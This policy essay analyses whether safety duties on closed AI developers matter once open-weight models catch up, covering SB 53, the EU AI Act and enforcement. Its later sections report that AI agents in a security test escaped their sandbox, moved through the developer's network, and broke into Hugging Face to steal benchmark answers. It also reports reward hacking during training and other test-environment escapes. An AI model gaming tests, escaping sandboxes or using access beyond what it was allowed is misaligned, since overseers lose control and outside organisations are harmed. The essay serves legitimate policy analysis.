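Suppose a new closed model has a capability that would cause an amount of harm h each month if its developer did nothing. The duties prevent a share r of that harm until an open-weight equivalent arrives after L months. By then the developer, regulators and defenders have learned something about the danger, and what they learned prevents a smaller share d of the harm for another T months. Then

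Harm avoided = r·h·L + d·h·T

The delay term is r·h·L, and the learning term is d·h·T. Setting h to 1 expresses both in months' worth of harm. If the duties prevent 60% of the harm for five months, the delay term is 0.6 × 1 × 5 = 3. If the lessons then prevent 5% of the harm for five years (60 months), the learning term is 0.05 × 1 × 60 = 3. The terms are equal because the lasting effect is a twelfth as strong but lasts twelve times as long.

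These numbers are illustrative. A five-month lag is within the range of the main estimates, but nobody has measured r or d. People who call the obligations futile are in effect assuming that d is zero, and those who disagree have to show that it isn't.

A shorter lag reduces the delay term but not the learning term. With a lag of three months (L = 3), which is about the current lag by Raschka's measure, the delay term falls to 1.8, and lessons that prevent 3% of the harm for five years would match it. With a lag of eight months, the delay term is 4.8, and the lessons would have to prevent 8% of the harm over the same five years.

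The result depends just as much on T. A finding about how people jailbreak one company's filter may be useless within a year, and with T = 12 the learning term is only 0.6. Five years is more plausible for a repaired flaw in widely used software, or for a DNA-screening system that works regardless of which model a customer has consulted.

Both r and d should include only what the law adds to what companies would do anyway. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public without a legal order, so a law requiring the same would have prevented little extra harm from that model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, replies that the decision was voluntary and that little in today's rules would reliably make the next developer do the same. On this view, the law's r depends mainly on what the least careful regulated company would do without it.

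The model holds h constant, though harm probably rises once anyone can run a capability without filters, which would make the learning term larger. The model also leaves out compliance costs and the useful work that restrictions prevent, so an obligation could avoid some harm and still not be worth having.

### The delay recurs

The conclusion that the law gains "at most L months" applies to a single capability. As long as the best closed models keep improving, each generation starts a new delay. Suppose a new generation appears every ten months and adds a new danger of 1 unit of harm a month. Over five years there are six generations, and with the numbers above the delay terms add up to 18. The dangers people face from open models are then always five months behind the frontier.

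Obligations on closed developers keep providing a useful delay only if each generation of models brings a new danger. Once an open-weight model can give a novice all the help needed to make a known pathogen, a better closed model adds little to that risk, and the delay for that capability is over. The benefit recurs more readily in cybersecurity, because better models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed.

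The lag also has to persist. Lambert expects the best open-weight models to fall further behind in general ability. Although he advocates open models, in Interconnects he calls a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" because it lets people monitor the frontier while a useful open ecosystem survives. His range is longer than most measured lags.

### Which duties lose their value when the lead ends

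The duties differ in how much they depend on the lead:

| Duty | Main harm it addresses | Value once an open model is equally capable |
|---|---|---|
| Use restrictions, such as filters and customer checks | Misuse by outsiders | Little for that capability, because misusers can switch |
| Security of weights | Theft that would end the lead early | Little for that model, because a thief can download a substitute |
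| Disclosure duties | Dangers that regulators and defenders don't know about | Lasts as long as the findings also apply to open models |
| Whistleblower protection | Dangers or violations that a company hides | Unchanged |
| Internal controls | Accidents and loss of control inside the company | Unchanged |

The futility argument is strongest against use restrictions. A filter that blocks an attacker's requests in March does little to stop the attacker in September if they can by then download an equally capable model and remove its refusals. SB 53 doesn't require filters, but it can indirectly make them compulsory, because a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's copy of the act. A company that promises a filter in its framework therefore has to keep it, even after the filter stops making much difference.

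Securing a model's weights also loses its value once open models catch up, but the delay before they do depends on that security. If someone steals an unreleased model and publishes it, an open copy is available by the time the developer releases the model, or even earlier, and the developer's filters protect nobody from the stolen copies. A critic who thinks a five-month delay is worth something should therefore want developers to be required to secure the weights of every new generation.

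Disclosure can remain useful after open models catch up because it helps people who will face the open version later, so it matters who can read the reports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that SB 53 requires developers to publish their transparency reports, whereas the EU AI Act sends similar disclosures to regulators. A hospital's security team can't use a warning about the next generation of attacks if only officials in Brussels have seen it. California also keeps some information confidential. According to AGORA's text of the law, developers can redact trade secrets and security details, and summaries of risks from internal use go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

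Whistleblower protection doesn't depend on what other companies publish, because it concerns conduct inside the regulated company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection covers dangers from foundation models in general, so OpenAI's safety staff could use it to report a serious danger in one of the company's smaller open-weight models, even though the model is below the compute threshold for a transparency report.

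Internal controls address harms that can begin before any open equivalent exists. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that the company had never intended to release. The premise that misusers choose the least guarded model does not apply to such a case, because no misuser chose the model.

Open-weight developers have accidents too. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, cites researchers who found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems. A duty on closed developers doesn't prevent such accidents, but that doesn't make it futile, because preventing an escape at OpenAI doesn't cause another at Moonshot. Misuse is different, since an attacker whom OpenAI turns away may well use Moonshot's model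 instead.

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the main concern should be development inside the leading laboratories, because the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Open-weight models aren't yet good enough to do this, and the smaller laboratories lack the computing power to try. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, and so has a reason to direct concern away from them. danielms also demands a halt to frontier development, so the post supports regulating the leading developers but not the view that reports and internal procedures are enough.

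### Using the delay to adapt

Critics who say a law "only buys time" don't say what people could do with that time. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that trying to contain a dangerous capability permanently would fail, and would become more invasive each year. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reproducing a given level of capability falls quickly. Rules aimed at the frontier therefore apply to a few very large developers, while rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, have to cover more and more people.

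Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a danger becomes foreseeable and when the capability becomes widely available. Society can use this time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. For example, governments can help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. In the model above, adaptation uses L to raise d.

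Delaying wide access lengthens the buffer, and Toner welcomes the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private for months before open equivalents appear. Forecasting the danger earlier also lengthens it. When the essay appeared in 2025, Toner thought it was already clear that models would soon help novices create known pathogens, so the time to prepare had begun. A buffer that starts with a forecast can be much longer than the open-weight lag, which starts only when a closed model reaches the capability. Developers' tests for dangerous capabilities help make such forecasts.

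Toner explicitly exempts two subjects from the argument against nonproliferation. The first is anything about the frontier itself, such as how fast the best models are improving. The second is the risk that AI systems escape human control, because people have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. SB 53's duties on frontier testing and internal use largely fall under these exemptions, so critics can't use Toner's essay to dismiss them.

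Toner also admits that adaptation may fail, because several threats could arrive at once or a new technique could suddenly make published models much better at hacking. Amodei's objection concerns biology. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons, while defences would take years even in the best case, as with the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. Many software flaws can be fixed within a five-month buffer, but that is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Where adaptation is this slow, d stays small for years and the delay itself matters more.

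*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into development of a capability, its diffusion, its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Duties on developers act on the early stages and adaptation on the later ones. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to attempt; train employees to recognise such emails, so that it is less likely to succeed; and put false documents on its servers, so that the stolen files are worth less.

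Bernardi and colleagues think that measures aimed at developers become less practical as the number of developers grows. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced four years before their paper. They still recommend pre-release evaluations, outside scrutiny, incident reporting and staged release, because these measures provide the information society needs to identify dangers and adapt to them.

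But information doesn't produce a response by itself. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience attracts less political effort than restrictions because it needs money, legislation and cooperation from many bodies, while an executive order to a few AI companies needs only one decision. This is a serious difficulty for their own proposal and for the defence of SB 53. The value of what is learned depends on work by hospitals, software makers and governments, which the law doesn't require.

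The European think tank CEPS (2026) argues both sides of the case in one article. It says that restraint by closed developers "only holds" until open models catch up, but that defenders could use a six-month lag to prepare. For that to happen, CEPS wants leading developers to cooperate on safety thresholds and European regulators to turn such cooperation into a lasting norm. It also questions which defenders would benefit, since a European hospital may gain nothing from the delay if a developer shares a dangerous model only with large American companies.

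### Six months of warning

Scott Alexander is less worried about preparing in advance. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If developers have already learned to align closed models, or make them reliably do what people intend, those models will have six months to warn of dangerous open models and help plan a response. The aligned models would still have the advantage after that.

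This argument depends on closed models being aligned, and Alexander himself writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If closed models are dangerous too, a six-month lead means the danger arrives six months earlier, inside the leading companies. This again favours internal controls on those companies.

Alexander expects governments to act on misuse after the first small disaster. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, and that an attack that kills two people will be enough to bring heavy restrictions. He would therefore save political effort for the risk of AI takeover, where a hostile system might give no warning.

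He also gives what he considers the best counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that tools may go from slightly better to enormously better before anyone attempts an attack. He thinks it's more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they get easier, and that hacking will alarm people first anyway. But waiting for a disaster is also a problem because, although a government could then ban new open-weight releases, it couldn't recall the weights people already have. If those models can be used to do much more harm than the first attacker did, restrictions will come too late to cover them.

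### Extending the duties to open models

The futility argument assumes that the law leaves open models alone, and MacCarthy would answer it by having the law cover them too. The US government's voluntary testing programme apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy wants the programme to include them and the government to ban any model, open or closed, that fails the tests.

Critics say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by distilling or fine-tuning it. But MacCarthy understates the difference. Distillation takes many queries and usually produces a weaker copy. A developer can monitor fine-tuning on its own servers, while nobody can see what people do with downloaded weights.

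MacCarthy has a better answer to the claim that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. Most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and use, even if determined criminals still got hold of it. MacCarthy acknowledges that it would do much less about developers, servers and customers outside the United States, and he proposes cooperating with China to deal with those.

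## Can the laws be enforced against foreign developers and published weights?

Nobody can take back published weights, but regulators have some leverage over most foreign developers. Most of them want customers in Europe or America, and regulators can act on the services and payments that connect them to those customers. The futility argument is therefore only partly right that open-weight models are out of the law's reach.

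### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to compel developers to cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint experts to do so. It can then tell the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

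Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the office can ask for all the access that a developer's own employees have, including the weights and the servers that run the model. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. Officials can download and test an open-weight model themselves, but they still need the developer to provide information that isn't in the file, such as safety test results and total training compute.

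Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, withholding information, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refused requests, but the article has only one. For any developer with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which would be roughly a sixth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue.

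Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, where the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or the public interest, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening proceedings.

This matters more for open weights than for closed models, since it could stop a release before anyone has a copy. But the office has to know the release is coming. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building a systemic-risk model, and a developer that ignores this duty can publish the weights before the office has looked at them.

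The office also has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 staff in the evaluation unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had over 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

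### An address in Europe

A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. According to Article 54 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the office why. Regulators thus get a contact in Europe and possibly a warning, but they can't fine the representative, because Article 101 applies only to the developer.

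Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was probably below the EU's compute threshold, so Moonshot would not need a representative for it if its licence counts as open source.

European data protection law has a similar requirement to appoint a representative. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of how regulators dealt with the Chinese company, calls the requirement an important means of enforcement, though it also finds structural limits to enforcing European law abroad. CEPS, however, thinks a representative is of little use once copies of the weights are spreading.

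### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their stricter duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

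Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On safety, the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

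Other questions, about copyright, went to developers that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal inquiries. An open-weight developer can answer the questions about outside evaluators and recommendations as well as any other developer, but the questions about theft and monitoring are mostly pointless once the weights are public.

The Commission didn't name the recipients. Virkkunen said some developers of the most advanced models were among them, and that others got no request because they were already in close dialogue with the office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. That description would fit the Chinese open-weight developers, none of which has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Christoph notes that the Commission has also said companies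 outside the code can expect more requests. But "Asia" could mean South Korea or Japan, and nobody has publicly confirmed that a Chinese developer received a request.

MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* reports, citing an internal document, that the AI Office was closely monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors. The office can monitor a company without asking it for anything, so this doesn't show that the office sent DeepSeek a request.

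The only named recipients of these requests are OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. OpenAI has published some open-weight models, but the requests concern other systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

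Requests like these are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer or ordered any measure under these rules. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, but no formal complaint against an open-weight developer is publicly known.

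Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is not "on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). After four months, enforcement is still at an early stage. Christoph points out that the Commission issued no fines in its first year of enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but that platforms took compliance more seriously once the Commission began asking questions. Those platforms had large businesses in Europe, however, and a Chinese laboratory that earns little there has less reason to react the same way.

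### What a recall can do to published weights

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This is straightforward for a closed model, because the developer can switch it off. It is much less clear what recalling published weights would involve.

The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot. *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines a recall as "any measure aiming to" get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. A withdrawal aims to stop a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. If the same definitions apply to models, a developer under a recall order could delete its official files, close its own service to Europeans and ask other sites to remove their copies, but it couldn't disable copies on private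 machines. Because the definition depends on a measure's aim rather than its result, the developer might comply fully even if thousands of copies stayed in use.

CEPS uses DeepSeek as an example of how little a ban does to stop copies of a model. After the company's chatbot became popular in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, and Italy banned the app within 72 hours. But the weights remained free to download, including from Hugging Face. CEPS argues that to ban an open model, governments would have to enforce a licence restriction on a file that spreads through mirror sites, file-sharing networks and repositories in many countries.

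The argument is convincing about the file, but CEPS goes too far when it says that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models are not subject to European enforcement. The same article acknowledges that the AI Act already covers developers outside the EU. Italy's ban, still in force a year later, also affected something DeepSeek controlled, its own service. *DeepSeek One Year Later* finds that the company accommodated European regulators reluctantly but eventually took meaningful remedial steps. The study attributes its uneven response to different regulators partly to how much leverage each had and what the company stood to gain in each market. These cases were about personal data, which a company can protect by changing how it runs its service. Such changes can't remove a dangerous ability from weights that people have already downloaded.

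### Where the law can still act

The laws are easiest to enforce against the developer's own hosted service. Most people who use a large open-weight model don't own the hardware to run it, so they use the developer's app or pay for access to its servers. The developer has as much control over that service as a closed developer has and can, for example, block a whole country. An order to restrict the service would also cost the developer revenue.

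Regulators could also target cloud companies that run the same weights for their customers. Many of these companies are American or European. Under the Commission's guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields summarises them, a developer outside the EU normally remains responsible for its model when another company builds it into an AI system and sells that system in Europe. If the developer has clearly excluded such use, responsibility shifts to the company that brought the model to Europe. A Chinese developer could therefore avoid the Act by barring European use in its licence, but a business that sold a product built on the model in Europe anyway would take over the duties, and regulators could easily reach that business. It is less clear how this applies to a host that rents out servers and lets its customers choose the model.

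CEPS puts most hope in repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which it calls the "chokepoint" that the files pass through. It wants the EU to give them duties of their own. The Digital Services Act already requires hosting sites to deal with notices about illegal content, and a model the Commission had ordered off the market might qualify, though this reading is untested. Removing the files from the main repositories would, like the ban MacCarthy proposes, hinder casual users more than criminals. Developers could still publish through Chinese repositories such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

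Businesses that use the model are the last point of control. A bank or hospital is unlikely to keep using a model under a recall order, since its lawyers, insurers and customers would object, so regulators can probably push an open model out of most lawful commercial use in Europe. The order would come too late to prevent misuse of that model, but a developer that expects a recall has a reason to test its next model properly before publishing it.

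### California's weaker hold

SB 53 gives California far less power over any developer, foreign or domestic. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and smaller frontier developers do not face that penalty for ignoring their duties; it applies only to large ones. The act also does not let officials demand access to a model or order it off the market.

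To sue a company with no office in California, the attorney general would first have to convince a court that it has jurisdiction over the company. This usually means showing that the company deliberately did business in the state and that the case is connected with that business. Selling access to Californian customers would be good evidence, while uploading weights to a public site that Californians happen to use would be much weaker evidence. If the state won against a Chinese company, it would have to find the company's money or property in the United States, because a Chinese court is unlikely to collect an American penalty.

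The attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53 yet. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused San Francisco-based OpenAI of releasing a closed model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation.

### Which open-weight developers have something to lose

Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have the most to lose, because they have offices, staff and customers in both markets and a fine of 3% of their turnover would be billions of dollars. Mistral AI is smaller, but its headquarters are in Paris, so it can hardly avoid the Commission.

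Alibaba is the most exposed of the Chinese developers because it sells cloud computing and consumer goods in Europe. Its annual revenue is above $100 billion, so a fine could also reach billions if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover. A California penalty of $1 million would barely matter to it.

Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to their models and would lose European customers if the Commission restricted their services. Public figures don't show clearly how much they earn in Europe, so it is hard to tell how much this would hurt them. The Commission would struggle to collect a fine from either company now, but it has five years to impose one. Each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years in total. A developer that ignores a request in 2026 could therefore still have to pay if it opens a European office in 2030. DeepSeek probably has the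 least to lose, since it grew out of a hedge fund and has already put up with a long ban in Italy.

Regulators can most easily reach American and European developers, but those developers do not determine the open-weight lag, so strict enforcement against them alone would not change it. If the EU or California could also delay the leading Chinese releases until the best American open-weight model caught up, the lag would grow by a little under four months, judging by Raschka's release-day lags for Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

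## Does reporting by frontier developers give governments early warning?

Strict enforcement against American and European developers would do little to delay open models. It could still give governments early warning of what those models will soon be able to do, because the leading closed developers usually reach new capabilities first. In 2026 governments had several months' notice of one dangerous capability, mostly because a company chose to announce it. When AI models broke into another company's servers that July, California's incident-reporting duty didn't apply.

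### What developers have to report

Officials in California can learn about frontier models in five ways under SB 53. The details here come from AGORA's copy of the act.

| Information | Who gets it | When | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | the public | reviewed yearly; changes published within 30 days | which capabilities a large developer counts as dangerous, and what it plans to do about them |
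| Transparency report | the public | by the day of release | for large developers, the results of risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them |
| Incident report | the state's Office of Emergency Services | within 15 days of discovery | what went wrong, and whether it happened during internal use |
| Summary of risk from internal use | the Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | dangers from models the public may not have yet |
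| Whistleblower report | the attorney general, among others | no deadline | dangers or violations the company has kept quiet about |

The deadline falls from 15 days to 24 hours if a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an authority suited to the incident, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

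From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws share the same main elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the EU, the developer of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for its signatories, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

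The EU requires much more detail in incident reports than California does. A Californian report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. An EU report must also cover the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the developer's response, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. It must include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs people gave the model and any safeguards that failed. Officials need this detail to judge whether the next open-weight model will have the same problem, because that depends on whether the same cause is present.

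The summaries of internal use could give the earliest warning, since developers often use a model themselves for months before selling it. But if a developer starts using a new model the day after sending a summary, the next summary isn't due for three months. If it releases the model after two months, it will publish its transparency report before the confidential summary is due, so the summary may give the government no early warning.

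From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar report on what whistleblowers have disclosed.

### Why a warning outlasts the lead

Reports from closed developers tend to be more useful to governments because open models catch up, although critics argue that duties on closed developers stop mattering once an equally capable open model arrives. If open models never caught up, a finding that a closed model can attack company networks would mostly concern its developer, which could restrict access. Because they do catch up, the finding also gives everyone else early warning of what open models will be able to do. With a lag of four to eight months, a capability that a closed model shows in April will probably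 be free to download between August and December.

Findings about flaws in common training methods make especially useful forecasts, because open-weight developers probably use those methods too.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, makes a broader case for collecting such information. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The law leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor's office released before the legislature passed SB 53, first outlined this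 "trust but verify" approach.

This argument holds even if closed developers have only a short lead over open ones. If reports show, for example, that models often escape from test environments, lawmakers can use that evidence to write rules for open-weight developers too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, so more governments may soon rely on this kind of evidence.

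The law does much more trusting than verifying, however. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own frameworks. It has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. (Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken jobs with an interest in the outcome, including one at California's Office of Emergency Services and one at Anthropic.)

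### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time, then published them on 28 August. Governments therefore had four to five months' notice that people might soon be able to download a model that builds complete working attacks on software by itself.

The notice was probably longer for the full range of Mythos Preview's capabilities, since Barry's cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from 28 August gives late January to late February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. By that measure, GLM-5.3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview when its weights came out, so defenders still had some time left, though nobody can say how much.

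Mandatory reporting seems to have added little in the case of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to selected companies to help them secure their software. This probably counts as deployment under California's SB 53, because the companies were using the model and not mainly evaluating it. If so, the law required a transparency report. But Anthropic wanted people to know about the model's hacking ability, because that was its reason for not selling the model. The UK's AI Security Institute then measured the jump in capability, and its testing didn't depend on SB 53 either.

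The EU knew about Mythos from the announcement but couldn't examine the model. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos but had made less progress than with OpenAI, which had offered access to its own new model (reported by Hargreaves Lansdown). IAPP reported that Regnier also said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. Those powers began on 2 August, 26 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so for about four-fifths of the notice period the AI Office could request access but not require it.

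Reporting duties would matter more for a developer that had a model like Mythos Preview and preferred not to disclose it. SB 53 would require that developer to publish a risk summary on release and, before release, to send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use. Californian officials may even have learned about Mythos Preview from these confidential summaries before April, but outsiders can't check.

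### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The incident that tested the reporting system began with an OpenAI safety test of how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack software. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn known types of security flaw into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI reduced their tendency to refuse and left out the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

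The test environment had no direct internet connection, and the models could install software only through an internal server that fetched packages for them. The models found a flaw in that server that its maker didn't know about, used it to escape the environment, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to ExploitGym. They used stolen passwords and more unknown flaws to get into its servers, then took the answers from its database. As far as OpenAI could tell, the models did this to cheat on the test.

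Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an account belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

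- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board inside the network, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, according to Willison (2026). It had already detected and stopped the intrusion.
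- On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took over a machine beneath their own test environment and went on to gain administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

A shorter reporting deadline might not have helped. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had run from the alert of 27 June, a report would have been due on 12 July, four days before Hugging Face's announcement. Under New York's 72-hour rule, it would have been due on 30 June, but the agents may not have reached Hugging Face by then. A deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't help if the staff who see the warning don't recognise it as an incident.

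The investigation did produce information that should remain useful after OpenAI loses its lead. OpenAI told the maker of the package server about the flaw, and fixing it protects the server's users from every model, open or closed. OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. When the tools that agents were supposed to use didn't work, some agents exploited their environment instead and received a reward for finishing the task. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program broke in and copied the original. Any developer that trains agents this way can check for the same problem, including Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI published these findings though no reporting law required it to.

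There were other cases. On 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed a similar incident.

### Why California required no report

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
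- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour.

The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit the first three. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. Under the act, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

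The last category comes closest to covering the incident because it doesn't require harm. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to bring out skill at attacking software, not deception of OpenAI. But someone would still have to show that the models had deceived the company and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident didn't meet the threshold.

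Lawmakers had narrowed the definition in a late amendment to SB 53, which limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho that leaving out cases like this one was a mistake.

The law partly covered the incident. Because it happened during internal use, OpenAI had to include any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk in its next confidential summary. An employee who saw the warning signs in May could also have reported them to the attorney general with some protection against dismissal. Neither route would have warned Hugging Face in time.

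### What Brussels knew

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained about the incident, "We learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public (Foo, 2026). Both statements can be true if the AI Office got a private warning and members of Parliament found out when the public did.

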